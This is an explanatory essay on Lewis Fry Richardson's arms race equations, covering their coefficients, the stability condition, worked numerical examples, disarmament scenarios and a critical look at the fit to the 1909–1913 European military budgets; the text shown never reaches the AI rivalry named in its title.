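# Richardson's arms race equations: when rival build-ups settle, when they run away, and what this says about AI rivalry

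## What was Richardson trying to describe, and what do the terms in his equations mean?

Richardson's two linked equations describe an arms race between two rivals. Each rival adds arms in response to the other's arms and slows down as its own become a burden. Each also has a standing grievance or goodwill that pushes its arms up or down regardless of what the other side does. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, first worked out the idea during the First World War and returned to it in the 1930s. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the economist Ron Smith (2020) compares the equations to supply and demand because most later analysts of arms races, including many who think the equations are wrong, have organised their thinking around them.

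### Richardson and the dates of the work

Richardson (1881–1953) was born into a Quaker family in Newcastle upon Tyne. A peat company asked him how best to drain a bog. The equations for the problem had no exact solution, so he devised ways to find an approximate one, first by drawing graphs and then by arithmetic. He later used the arithmetical method in weather forecasting. In 1916 he resigned from the Meteorological Office, which had refused him leave, and joined the Friends' Ambulance Unit in France.

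He wrote most of *Mathematical Psychology of War*, his first paper on the causes of war, there with the men of his ambulance convoy, and he dedicated it to them, as Gleditsch (2020) notes in *Lewis Fry Richardson*. He had it printed at his own expense in 1919. According to Ashford (2004), in *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, it already contained the central idea that the rate at which one nation's warlike activity grows depends on its opponent's current activity.

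He then largely left the subject alone until 1935, when the failure of the Geneva disarmament conference brought him back to it. That year he published two letters in *Nature*, and *Time* printed his pair of equations a week after the first. His monograph *Generalized Foreign Politics* followed in 1939. He never found a publisher for his longer book, *Arms and Insecurity*, and issued it himself on microfilm in 1947 and 1949. Most later writers cite the printed edition of 1960, which appeared seven years after his death.

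### The two equations, term by term

Write x for the arms of one side, y for the arms of the other, and t for time. The equations are:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Each line is a differential equation, which gives the speed at which a quantity is changing. The expression dx/dt is the speed at which x is rising, or falling if the number is negative. To find the arms levels at a later date, one starts from known levels, works out both speeds, uses them to estimate the levels a short time later, and repeats the process from the new levels.

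The defence coefficients k and l measure how fast one side adds arms for each unit of arms the other side holds. If x and y are military budgets and k is 0.1 per year, then every £100 million in the rival's budget pushes the first side's budget up by £10 million a year. The fatigue coefficients α and β measure how strongly a side's own level of arms holds it back. All four are rates, with the unit "per year", as the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* point out. A rate of this kind also fixes a span of time: with α at 0.2 per year, no rival and no grievance, a budget would shrink to a little over a third of its size in five years. (If the two sides hold different things, say warships against submarines, then k has to convert one into the other as well, and its unit is warships per submarine per year.)

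The grievances g and h are not multiplied by either side's arms, so their unit is arms per year. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, described them as feelings "not about arms but about the treaty-situation", so he let them take either sign. A grievance is positive for a dissatisfied nation and negative for a contented one. The defence and fatigue coefficients are always positive.

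As an invented example, let x and y be annual budgets in millions of pounds, with k and l both 0.1 per year, α and β both 0.2 per year, and g and h both 10. If the first side spends 80 and the second 140, the first side's budget changes at a rate of 14 − 16 + 10, a rise of 8 a year, and the second's at 8 − 28 + 10, a fall of 10 a year. A year later the budgets are roughly 88 and 130, and both changes have slowed, to a rise of 5.4 a year and a fall of 7.2. Both budgets are heading for 100, where the rival's arms and the grievance together add 20 a year and fatigue subtracts 20, so neither budget changes.

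An equilibrium is a pair of levels at which neither side is changing. Setting dx/dt to zero gives x = (ky + g)/α, the level at which the first side would hold steady for a given y. With the invented figures, this is x = 0.5y + 50. On a graph of x against y this is a straight line, the first side's reaction line. The first side adds arms when x is below the level the line gives, and cuts them when x is above it. The second side has its own reaction line, and the equilibrium is where the two cross. Unless the lines are parallel, they cross exactly once, though possibly at negative values. Smith gives a historical example of such a reaction rule, Britain's policy before 1914 of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

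The grievance terms imply something Richardson thought important, that mutual disarmament does not last if grievances remain. If both sides scrap all their arms, x and y are zero and the defence and fatigue terms vanish, but dx/dt still equals g and dy/dt still equals h. With the invented figures, each budget starts to climb again at £10 million a year. One-sided disarmament does not last either. If only the second side disarms, its budget changes at a rate of lx + h, which is zero only if its rival is also unarmed and it has no grievance of its own, or if its goodwill exactly cancels the effect of its rival's arms. Richardson kept the phrase "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction" for the case in which x, y, g and h are all zero.

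The terms are also hard for a rival to tell apart. In the example, the upward push of 24 on the first side's budget consists of 14 from the other side's arms and 10 from grievance, but the other side sees only a rising budget. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quotes Richardson's view in *Arms and Insecurity* that much of what people blame as aggressive intention is "really only defensiveness", which in his notation means they attribute to g what is due to k.

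### What x, y and fatigue can stand for

So far x has been a budget, but Smith lists several things it could represent: military spending, warships, warheads, the accuracy of missiles, or something psychological such as hostility. The two sides may also compete in different things, as castle builders and makers of siege equipment once did. The actors might be countries, alliances, individual decision makers or terrorist groups, and the time involved might be months or centuries.

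The same equations mean different things depending on whether x is a budget or a fleet. A budget is a flow of money per year, whereas a fleet is a stock. If x is a budget, equilibrium means that spending is steady, though the fleets may still be growing, whereas if x is a fleet, it means that the number of ships has stopped changing. So saying that a race "has settled" is ambiguous unless we know what x measures.

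Richardson's definition of x changed over time. When a critic objected that an endless rise in arms costs looked more like bankruptcy than war, he replied that x was not simply a cost or a threat, but "threats minus co-operation". He used trade to measure cooperation, and when he tested the equations on the budgets of the European alliances before 1914, he set x equal to a side's defence spending minus its exports to the other side. A country that spends £50 million on arms and sells its rival £60 million of goods then has an x of −10. This definition gives a meaning to the negative values that the equations can produce, whereas a count of battleships cannot be negative. But it relies on the strong assumption that a pound of exports reassures a rival exactly as much as a pound of arms alarms it.

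The fatigue coefficient, α, is open to at least as many interpretations, and Smith gives three. Richardson meant exhaustion, which slows a country's build-up more as its spending rises. But α could equally measure how fast a government moves toward its chosen level of arms, or bureaucratic inertia.

Each interpretation gives the same equation. Suppose a government wants the arms level x* and closes a fixed fraction α of the gap each year. Then dx/dt = α(x* − x). If the level it wants depends on its rival, with x* = (ky + g)/α, multiplying out gives ky + g − αx, which is the right-hand side of Richardson's equation for x. The algebra is the same if the cause is inertia, but then α is small because ministries are slow and contracts are long, not because the government chose it. Richardson also considered a nation that reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, so that dx/dt = K(y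 − x) − αx + g. Collecting terms gives Ky − (K + α)x + g, which has the same form, but the K in the coefficient of x comes from rivalry, not fatigue.

Budget figures alone cannot show whether α measures exhaustion or speed of adjustment, but the two interpretations predict different results if α doubles. If α measures exhaustion, the first side in the example feels the burden of arms twice as keenly, and its reaction line drops from 0.5y + 50 to 0.25y + 25. It will settle for half the arms at any given level of threat. If α measures speed of adjustment, k and g double along with it, so the side still wants 0.5y + 50 but gets there faster. An arms controller who hoped to calm a race by making weapons more burdensome would therefore succeed only if α measures exhaustion.

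Smith regards this vagueness as both the strength and the weakness of the model. Researchers in many fields could use the same two equations to raise good questions, but nobody could say precisely what the model predicted or what evidence would count against it. In his work on meteorology, Richardson had known exactly what each variable in his fluid equations measured, but he left readers to decide what the variables in his arms race equations measured. A statistical estimate of α is hard to judge without knowing why α should take one value rather than another, and researchers who can choose freely among measures, periods and extra variables can keep searching until the result agrees with what they already believed. The vagueness doesn't affect the mathematics, but a claim about a particular rivalry is incomplete until its author has said what x is, over what period the coefficients hold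 steady, and which explanation of fatigue the claim assumes.

### People who do not stop to think

Richardson's equations leave out the ways governments deliberate, bargain and bluff. In *Arms and Insecurity* he wrote that they show only what people would do "if they did not stop to think". He went on to say that instinct and tradition would produce this process if people made no serious intellectual and moral effort to control them, but that it was not inevitable.

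Richardson left deliberation out because he was describing large groups. In the 1951 article he argued that they behave more regularly than individuals do, so it is instructive to treat them as deterministic, meaning that their present state fixes their future, as long as one remembers that this is "a caricature". Anatol Rapoport, in his encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, connects this approach to the years Richardson spent on the weather, which looks like chance to anyone who doesn't know the laws that govern air masses. Richardson likewise treated war as a mass process in which the individual counts for little. He had little choice but to reason from motives, since by his count there had been only three great arms races, too few for statistics.

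In *Arms and Insecurity*, Richardson also imagines a critic who complains that his description leaves out the leader who plans aggression like a game of chess. Richardson concedes this, but answers that the leader's moves are only partly free, as though springs tied the chessmen to heavy weights beyond the board.

That is a fair defence of the equations as a baseline, but it also makes them hard to test, because any race that departs from them can be put down to somebody having stopped to think. Some critics reject the starting point altogether. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, a German peace researcher, who argued in 1990 that states arm mainly for reasons internal to their own armaments policy and that the action-reaction account is highly dubious. In Richardson's notation, k and l would then be close to zero, and there would be no race in his sense to explain.

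### Stable equations and stable peace

An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. In the invented example, the equilibrium at 100 is stable because budgets of 80 and 140 drift back toward it. Stability here is only a mathematical property of the solution to the two equations. If both grievances rise from 10 to 100 and the other coefficients stay the same, the equilibrium moves to 1,000 each. It is as stable as before, although the two countries are now ten times as heavily armed and far angrier with each other.

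Smith therefore separates arms race stability, which is a property of the solution, from strategic stability, a looser term that concerns the danger of war itself. The equations have no variable for a decision to attack. Richardson linked the two ideas by separately suggesting that arms growing at an ever faster rate could lead to war, though he acknowledged that some conflicts had begun without an arms race. Rapoport explains that, depending on where the two sides start, an unstable system may either build up arms without limit or move through total disarmament into ever-increasing cooperation. Stability depends on whether αβ is greater than kl, and neither side's grievance enters that comparison.

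## When do the equations settle, and when do they run away?

A race in Richardson's equations settles if αβ, the product of the two fatigue coefficients, is greater than kl, the product of the two defence coefficients. If kl is greater, the equilibrium is unstable, and arms either grow without limit or dwindle, depending on the grievances and where the two sides start.

### Finding the equilibrium and testing it

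At an equilibrium both rates of change are zero, so

αx − ky = g

βy − lx = h

Multiplying the top line by β and the bottom line by k, then adding them, removes y. Multiplying by l and α instead removes x. The results, with asterisks for equilibrium values, are:

x* = (βg + kh)/(αβ − kl)

y* = (lg + αh)/(αβ − kl)

To find out whether the two sides return to these levels after a disturbance, we can measure each side's arms as a deviation from equilibrium, X = x − x* and Y = y − y*. The grievance terms then cancel, leaving dX/dt = kY − αX and dY/dt = lX − βY.

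Now look for a disturbance that keeps its proportions while it grows or shrinks at a constant rate λ, so that dX/dt = λX and dY/dt = λY. Substituting these gives (λ + α)X = kY and (λ + β)Y = lX. Multiplying the two together and cancelling XY leaves (λ + α)(λ + β) = kl, or

λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0

The two solutions are the eigenvalues, the growth or decay rates built into the system:

λ = ½[−(α + β) ± √((α − β)² + 4kl)]

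The two eigenvalues add up to −(α + β) and multiply to αβ − kl. With positive fatigue the sum is negative, so at least one eigenvalue is negative. If αβ is greater than kl, the product is positive, so both must be negative and every disturbance dies away. If αβ is less than kl, one eigenvalue is positive, and almost any disturbance contains a part that grows. Grievances cannot affect stability because neither g nor h appears in the quadratic. Both sides must feel fatigue, though, because if either feels none, αβ is zero and any mutual reaction, however weak, makes the equilibrium unstable.

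The expression under the square root is a square plus a positive number, so both eigenvalues are real. Oscillation requires complex eigenvalues, so two nations in this model never swing up and down repeatedly, though one can overshoot once. In the earlier example, with budgets of 80 and 140 heading for 100, the smaller budget passes 100 after five and a half years, peaks at about 102 after eleven, and then sinks back toward 100 without crossing it again. Repeated swings require something the equations leave out, such as a delay before each side responds.

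### A race that settles

Suppose k = 0.3, l = 0.2, α = 0.4 and β = 0.5 per year, and both grievances are 7 units of arms per year. The equilibrium is stable because αβ, at 0.20, is greater than kl, at 0.06. The first side settles at (3.5 + 2.1)/0.14 = 40 units and the second at (1.4 + 2.8)/0.14 = 30. The eigenvalues, −0.2 and −0.7, are the roots of λ² + 0.9λ + 0.14 = 0.

Each eigenvalue describes how one kind of disturbance shrinks. If one side is above its equilibrium level and the other is below by the same amount, the imbalance shrinks at a rate of 0.7 per year and halves in about a year. If both are too high or both too low, by amounts in the ratio of three to two, the disturbance shrinks at a rate of 0.2 per year and takes three and a half years to halve. Any other disturbance is a mixture of these two. The two sides therefore correct an imbalance between them much faster than a level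 that is too high or too low for both.

Without a rival, the first side would hold g/α, or 17.5, and the second h/β, or 14. Rivalry more than doubles both levels in this example. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) writes the whole model in terms of the levels each side would hold without a rival.

The stability condition can be explained without eigenvalues. For each extra unit its rival holds, the first side wants k/α = 0.75 of a unit more, and the second wants l/β = 0.4 of a unit more. Suppose the first side acquires one extra unit for some outside reason. The second responds by adding 0.4, and the first responds to that by adding 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. The first side's next two additions are 0.09 and 0.027, so the extra arms add up to a finite total. The race settles whenever each extra unit a side acquires leads it to add less than one unit in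 the next round. That amount is kl/(αβ), so the condition is equivalent to αβ > kl.

On a graph with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the condition is that the first side's reaction line must be steeper than the second's. The first side's line has slope α/k, here 1.33, and starts at 17.5 on the horizontal axis. The second side's line has slope l/β, here 0.4, and starts at 14 on the vertical axis. Because the first line is steeper, the two cross, at (40, 30). If k and l rise, the first line becomes flatter and the second becomes steeper, so the crossing moves outward. Once the first line is no longer steeper than the second, they do not cross at any positive levels.

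A race can settle even if one side reacts strongly to its rival's arms. If only the first side becomes more sensitive, with k doubling to 0.6, it wants 1.5 units for every unit its rival holds. But the second side still wants only 0.4 units for every unit the first side holds, so each unit the first side adds leads it to want only 0.6 more. The second side's restraint keeps the race from running away, but its own arms still rise from 30 to about 53, while the first side's settle at about 96.

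### A race that runs away

If both defence coefficients rise to k = 0.6 and l = 0.5 and nothing else changes, the product kl is 0.30, which exceeds the αβ of 0.20. The quadratic becomes λ² + 0.9λ − 0.1 = 0, with solutions −1.0 and +0.1. The positive solution means growth at 0.1 per year, which doubles a quantity in about seven years. The equilibrium formula gives −77 and −63, far from any level at which two armed countries could start.

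The table shows both sides' arms if they start from nothing with grievances of 7.

| Years from the start | k = 0.3, l = 0.2 | k = 0.6, l = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 and 6 | 8 and 7 |
| 5 | 25 and 20 | 49 and 42 |
| 10 | 34 and 26 | 131 and 110 |
| 20 | 39 and 29 | 487 and 407 |

After one year the two races are hard to tell apart, because at low levels grievance accounts for most of the build-up in both. The difference appears only once each side has enough arms for the other to react to. The seven-year doubling time applies to the distance from the equilibrium at −77 and −63, so the arms themselves grow faster than that at first and approach the seven-year rate only later.

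No real build-up can grow forever. Beckmann and colleagues suggest reading endless growth in the equations as a sign that the conflict will reach a level where it changes in kind, for instance by turning into open hostilities. The equations don't determine that level, so it has to come from elsewhere.

In a runaway race the two sides stay surprisingly close. In the table the first side's arms approach six-fifths of the second's, whatever the starting levels. The reason is easiest to see if the rivals have the same coefficients, so that k = l and α = β. Adding the two equations gives the total, and subtracting them gives the gap:

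d(x + y)/dt = (k − α)(x + y) + g + h

d(x − y)/dt = −(k + α)(x − y) + g − h

The total runs away if k is greater than α. The gap always settles at (g − h)/(k + α), because −(k + α) is always negative. Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera (1975), in *Complete Solution to Richardson's Arms Race Equations*, complained that researchers usually assumed equal coefficients and then tested only the equation for the total. This leaves out a prediction that could count against the model. If two budgets both grew exponentially while the gap between them also widened exponentially, they would fit the equation for the total but contradict the equation for the gap.

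### A race between two contented sides

Now both countries are contented, with g = h = −1, but the defence coefficients stay raised. Each country would shed arms if it had no rival. The equilibrium is (−0.5 − 0.6)/(−0.1) = 11 for the first side and (−0.5 − 0.4)/(−0.1) = 9 for the second. Both levels are positive, but the equilibrium is as unstable as before because the defence and fatigue coefficients have not changed.

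Adding the two equations shows what happens away from it. With these coefficients,

d(x + y)/dt = 0.1(x + y − 20)

So the line x + y = 20 divides the graph in two. If the countries hold 18 and 15, the first adds 0.8 a year and the second 0.5, and the race speeds up from there. If they hold 6 and 5, the first cuts 0.4 a year and the second 0.5, and they go on disarming. Only a pair that starts exactly on the line ends up at 11 and 9, and any accident will push it off. (With other coefficients the dividing line can have a different slope, but it always slopes downward, so more arms on one side lower the amount the other can hold before a race begins.)

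The countries at 18 and 15 are racing although neither has a grievance. An observer who saw both arsenals rising would probably conclude that at least one country had aggressive plans. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* connects this case to the "tragic moral dilemma" behind Richardson's remark that much of what people blame as aggression is really defensiveness. The equations show that a race is not evidence of aggressive intent on either side. Whether Richardson was right about any actual rivalry depends on the size and sign of g and h, which are hard to measure.

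According to American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, Richardson showed that a race can stabilise only if the fatigue and expense of preparing for war outweigh the threats each side perceives, a result it calls "hardly profound or surprising". That is a fair description of the stability condition when stated so loosely, but few people would guess without the algebra that the same two contented countries, reacting to each other in the same way, can either disarm completely or race without limit, depending on how many weapons they start with.

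### Other combinations of signs

The arms level x can fall below zero if it measures threats minus cooperation, as in Richardson's *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (1938), but not if it counts missiles. With Richardson's measure, the contented countries that start below the dividing line pass through zero and cooperate more and more.

Rapoport describes this peaceful outcome for unstable systems, but it is mostly theoretical for two aggrieved countries. With grievances of 7, the dividing line is x + y = −140, so they would be on the cooperative side only if cooperation already far outweighed threats.

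If arms cannot fall below zero, a side that reaches zero stays there for as long as its rate of change is negative. Most sign combinations are then straightforward, but when one side is aggrieved and the other contented, we also need to compare the contented side's goodwill with how strongly it would react to the aggrieved side's base level, the arms that side would hold with no rival. If the goodwill is greater, the contented side can remain disarmed.

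| Grievances | αβ greater than kl | αβ less than kl |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | Both sides settle at positive levels | Runaway race from any start |
| Both negative | Both disarm | Race above the dividing line; below it both disarm |
| Opposite signs, goodwill outweighs the reaction | The contented side disarms and the aggrieved side settles at its base level | Race above the dividing line; below it the contented side disarms and the aggrieved side settles at its base level |
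| Opposite signs, the reaction outweighs goodwill | Both sides settle at positive levels | Runaway race from any start |
| Both zero | Both disarm | Both stay at zero if nothing disturbs them, but any arms at all start a race |

(If only one grievance is zero, the outcome is the same as if it had the sign of the other.)

With the stable coefficients from the first example and a grievance of 7, the first side has a base level of 17.5. The second side reacts to this by adding 0.2 × 17.5 = 3.5 a year, before its goodwill is subtracted. If its goodwill is 2, it still arms, and the two sides settle at about 21 and 4. If its goodwill is 7, it disarms and the first side holds 17.5. The equilibrium formula gives 10 and −10 for that last case because it allows levels below zero, which represent active cooperation. That cooperation would reassure the first side and bring its arms down to 10, but it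 can't occur in a model where arms stop at zero.

The bottom row of the table relates to what Richardson called permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction, with no arms and no grievances. This peace survives small disturbances if αβ is greater than kl, but if αβ is less than kl, it lasts only until one side acquires a weapon. Two countries with high defence coefficients therefore need some goodwill, not just an absence of grievances, to have any margin for accidents.

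### When αβ equals kl

If the two products are exactly equal, the reaction lines are parallel and the equilibrium formula divides by zero. One eigenvalue is zero and the other is −(α + β). Suppose k = 0.5, l = 0.4, α = 0.4 and β = 0.5. Adding the equations gives d(x + y)/dt = g + h, so with grievances of 7 each, the total rises by 14 a year. Beckmann and colleagues say the consequences are much the same as in a runaway race. With positive grievances, arms do grow without limit, but they grow linearly, with no fixed doubling time. Beckmann and colleagues also write, mistakenly, that two sides with identical coefficients would produce this case. Identical coefficients make the lines parallel only if k also equals α. The symmetrical budgets that head for 100 have identical coefficients and are stable.

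Dartmouth's homework sheet *Differential Equations* asks what happens if the two reaction lines coincide when there are no grievances, and whether the two equations must have matching coefficients for this to happen. The example just given shows that they need not. Without grievances, both its lines become y = 0.8x, and every point on that line is an equilibrium. The countries' combined total never changes, so if they start at 60 and 30, they move to 50 and 40 and stay there. If an accident adds ten units, the total stays ten units higher.

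No real pair of countries would have exactly equal products, but when the products are nearly equal, even a stable race settles slowly and at high levels of arms. Suppose k in the first example rises from 0.3 to 0.9, with l still 0.2 and grievances still 7. Then kl is 0.18, still below 0.20, so the equilibrium is stable. But it lies at 490 and 210, and a disturbance to the general level of arms takes thirty years to halve. Two countries that start from nothing reach only about 176 and 79 after twenty years and are still adding arms, so people living through those years would have trouble believing that the race was going to settle.

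### What disarmament achieves

If two countries with grievances both disarm, how quickly they rearm depends on the coefficients. In the stable example, two countries that scrap everything are back at 34 and 26 after ten years, most of the way to their old levels of 40 and 30. In the runaway example, countries that scrap everything after reaching 131 and 110 repeat the previous ten years and end up at those levels again.

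In the stable example, disarmament by one side lowers both sides' arms only temporarily. If the second side scraps its 30 units, the first has no rival arms to react to and cuts its own from 40 to about 32 over two and a half years. By then the second has rebuilt to about 20 and the first begins to rearm. Both eventually return to their original levels.

One-sided disarmament is always temporary for an aggrieved nation, but where there is goodwill it can end the race. The contented countries described earlier were racing at 18 and 15 units, a total of 33. If the second scraps all 15 of its units, the total drops to 18, below the dividing line at 20. The second side rearms at first because its rival still holds 18 units, and it climbs back to between 7 and 8 in about four years. Meanwhile, the first side cuts its arms faster than the second adds them. Both then decline, reaching zero about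 23 years after the second side disarmed. Had the second side scrapped only 10 units, the total would have been 23 and the race would have resumed.

So a large enough cut, even by only one country, can permanently end a race between contented countries, but between aggrieved countries it only delays the build-up. A government would need to know both its own goodwill and its rival's to tell which situation it was in.

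### What each coefficient changes

Grievances move the equilibrium but don't affect its stability. In the stable example, each extra unit of grievance on the first side raises its own settled level by about 3.6 and its rival's by about 1.4. Without a rival, the same grievance would raise the first side's level by only 2.5, so rivalry amplifies the effect of grievance.

Reducing grievances can still matter a great deal in an unstable system. For the two aggrieved countries in the runaway example, cutting both grievances from 7 to 1 doesn't stop the race, but it reduces their total arms to a seventh at every date. They take about 26 years to reach the total they would otherwise have reached in ten. For the two contented countries, each extra unit of goodwill on either side raises the dividing line by 10. If each country's grievance moves from −1 to −2, the line rises from 20 to 40, and the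 pair at 18 and 15 disarm instead of racing, although their equilibrium is still unstable.

The defence and fatigue coefficients affect both where the equilibrium lies and whether it is stable. In the runaway example, raising the first side's fatigue coefficient from 0.4 to 0.7 lifts αβ to 0.35, above kl, and the race settles. But it settles at 154 and 168, which leaves both countries far more heavily armed than in the original stable example. Policies that raise αβ only slightly above kl will generally leave both sides heavily armed, because equilibrium arms levels are very high when the two products are nearly equal.

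This assumes that α measures exhaustion. If it measures speed of adjustment instead, k rises in proportion to α, so αβ and kl grow by the same factor and whichever was larger stays larger. If one government reacts twice as fast, the race settles or runs away sooner, but in these equations speed alone cannot turn a race that settles into one that runs away.

The stability condition also assumes that each side reacts to the level of its rival's arms. In a version by Beckmann and colleagues, each side reacts instead to how fast its rival is arming. The equilibrium then lies at the two base levels, and the race settles if each side answers an increase with a smaller one of its own, however weak its fatigue.

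In Richardson's rivalry version, each side reacts to the gap between the two arsenals, and the build-up can never run away. The strength of rivalry, K for the first side and L for the second, adds as much to each side's restraint as to its reaction, so the condition for stability becomes (α + K)(β + L) > KL, which always holds. Richardson did not doubt that such rivalry had some effect, but he concluded that it could not be an adequate description, because arms races do occur. His argument is weaker than it looks, because a stable system that starts from low levels can also produce decades of rising arms, as the pair heading for 490 and 210 does. Such a system cannot produce growth that keeps accelerating, so he needed evidence of a race that had accelerated over several years.

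## Did the arms race of 1909–1913 confirm the equations?

Between 1909 and 1913 the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary grew almost exactly as Richardson's equations predict for a runaway race. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because quite different causes could have produced the same growth, and the two alliances' separate budgets do not follow the equations.

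### Richardson's calculation

Richardson treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. His 1938 letter to *Nature* refers to Jacobsson's compilation *Armaments Expenditure of the World*, which *The Economist* published. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces the budgets from *Arms and Insecurity*, shown here in millions of pounds with a subtotal for each alliance.

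| Year | France | Russia | *France and Russia* | Germany | Austria-Hungary | *Germany and Austria-Hungary* | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 115.3 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 83.9 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 119.4 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 127.8 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 87.1 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 145.0 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 93.7 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 166.7 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 122.3 | 289.0 |

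The total rose by 45 per cent in four years. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) covers six great powers from 1908 and finds a rise of about 50 per cent, which was fast by the standards of the previous century.

Let U and V be the two sides' budgets, and U₀ and V₀ each side's exports to the other. Because Richardson defined arms as threats minus cooperation, x = U − U₀ and y = V − V₀. He then made three simplifying assumptions. The alliances were of similar size, so he set k = l and α = β, and he took exports to be constant. Adding the two equations gives

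d(U + V)/dt = (k − α)(U + V − C), where C = U₀ + V₀ − (g + h)/(k − α)

If this is right, a graph of how fast the total is rising against the total should be a straight line with slope k − α that reaches zero at C. Annual budgets do not show the speed of growth at any one moment, so Richardson plotted the rise from each year to the next against the average of the two years' totals, which gave him four points. The last column below shows where the best-fitting line passes.

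| Interval | Average total (£m) | Actual rise (£m) | Rise on the line (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 1910–11 | 209.85 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| 1912–13 | 263.85 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

The line has a slope of about 0.73 per year and reaches zero at about £195 million. Every point is less than £1 million from it. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson's conclusion that foreign politics had then been rather like a machine, somewhere between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man".

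Because the slope is positive, k is greater than α. With equal coefficients on both sides, kl is greater than αβ, so the equilibrium is unstable. The reaction must also have been very strong, because α cannot be negative and k is therefore at least 0.73 per year. Every £100 million of arms on one side, net of its exports to the other, pushed the other's budget up by at least £73 million a year.

The £195 million is the dividing line between racing and disarming. Richardson interpreted it as the amount of military spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. Actual spending in 1909 was £199 million, "and so began an arms race which led to World War I". On this interpretation, cutting the four budgets by just over 2 per cent that year, or adding £5 million of trade between the alliances, would have started a decline instead.

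"Goodwill" is a loose name for C, which combines trade with grievances. If exports between the alliances were worth less than £195 million, g + h must be negative, meaning the alliances were contented on balance; if exports were worth more, they were aggrieved. The graph alone is not enough to tell which, so the goodwill might have been only trade.

### How much the straight line proves

If Richardson's points lay exactly on the straight line, each year's rise would be about 2.15 times the one before. The actual ratios were 1.8, 2.4 and 2.1. Subtracting 195 from each year's total leaves roughly 4, 10, 20, 44 and 94, which follow the same pattern. Anything that made the rises roughly double each year would have put the points close to a straight line.

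The fit is still impressive. A line drawn through only the first three points predicts a rise of about £52 million in 1913, and the actual rise was £50 million. A formula that curved the right way only by chance would not usually predict so well.

The dividing line falls close to the 1909 total, but this is less impressive because it follows from the doubling. If the first rise is £5.6 million and each later rise is 2.15 times the one before, the 1909 total must be about £5 million above the level at which growth would be zero, whatever causes the growth. To show that goodwill explained that level, Richardson would have needed separate measurements of trade and grievance that also came to about £195 million.

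Extending the line backward gives totals of about £197 million for 1908 and £196 million for 1907, which would mean that the four powers spent those years almost exactly at an unstable equilibrium. Stevenson gives more ordinary reasons why army budgets had been flat, or nearly so, for most of the decade. Germany was giving priority to its navy, and its War Ministry feared that a larger army would be less reliable against unrest at home. In Austria-Hungary, the governments of the monarchy's two halves blocked expansion. The French army was in political disgrace after the Dreyfus Affair, and Russia was recovering from defeat by Japan and four poor harvests. Better harvests after 1909 gave Russia the revenue to rearm. In Richardson's terms, the fatigue coefficients or the grievances were changing, but his calculation treats them as constants.

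The assumption of constant trade is also doubtful. Trade between the two blocs was growing before the war, which by Richardson's reasoning should have slowed the race and pulled the later points below the line. No such shift appears in the data, so either trade reassured governments less than he assumed or something else offset its effect.

Richardson also chose this episode because a world war followed it. Stevenson describes a build-up between 1887 and 1893 that began much as this one did but ended in a relatively stable balance at a higher level of preparedness. A better test would have fitted the early years of both races and checked whether the slopes differed. The war also ended the series before the formula could fail. The formula gives totals of nearly £400 million for 1914 and more than £600 million for 1915, and no government could have kept up that pace for long.

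### The two alliances taken separately

In *Arms and Insecurity*, Richardson defended adding nations together by arguing that it smooths the statistics. But a single total cannot show who reacted to whom. It also cannot separate k from α, because a k of 0.73 with no fatigue (α = 0) produces the same slope as a k of 2.73 with an α of 2. An unopposed side with no grievance would keep its arms forever in the first case and lose 86 per cent of them in a year in the second.

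The gap between the two sides' budgets is a further test. If both sides have the same coefficients, the gap should approach a fixed value at a rate of k + α, which is at least 0.73 per year. Each year's change should therefore be in the same direction as the one before and less than half as large. The actual gap was 31.4, 34.0, 40.7, 51.3 and 44.4. It widened by more each year for three years and then narrowed.

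Perhaps only the assumption of equal coefficients is wrong. We can drop it by looking at how each side's annual rise changes over time, which cancels out constant grievances and constant trade. In Richardson's equation, the first side's annual rise should grow by k times its rival's annual rise, minus α times its own.

The annual Franco-Russian rise went from 4.1 in 1909–10 to 8.4 in 1910–11, when Germany and Austria-Hungary were adding only about 1.6 a year. Even with no fatigue, this requires a k of about 2.7. Over the last two intervals Germany and Austria-Hungary added an average of 17.6 a year, so with the same k the Franco-Russian rise should have increased by about 47, but it increased by 4.5. Allowing for fatigue makes the error larger, because k must then be higher to explain the earlier years. Even if France and Russia responded a year late, the equation predicts at least five times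 the actual change.

Two or three annual figures are too few to settle the matter, and budgets move in jumps. Still, the equations don't fit the separate alliances, even though they fit the combined total so well on the same figures. For example, the German budget was slightly lower in 1911 than in 1909, although France and Russia had together added £12.5 million to theirs. Then in 1913 it jumped by £27.2 million, more than half of the rise for all four powers.

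Governments were clearly reacting to one another by then. In Stevenson's account, the Moroccan crisis of 1911 led Germany to shift its priority from battleships to the army, and the Balkan war of 1912 led it to introduce a second army bill. France responded to the resulting German law of 1913 by extending military service from two years to three. This supports Richardson's idea that rivals arm in response to each other. But governments responded through occasional large laws, often prompted by a crisis, rather than by steadily adjusting in proportion to the other side's budget.

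### Growth that needs no rival

Economists call it an identification problem when different explanations predict the same data. Smith points out that exponential growth in arms could come from processes inside each country, or from both countries responding to a third.

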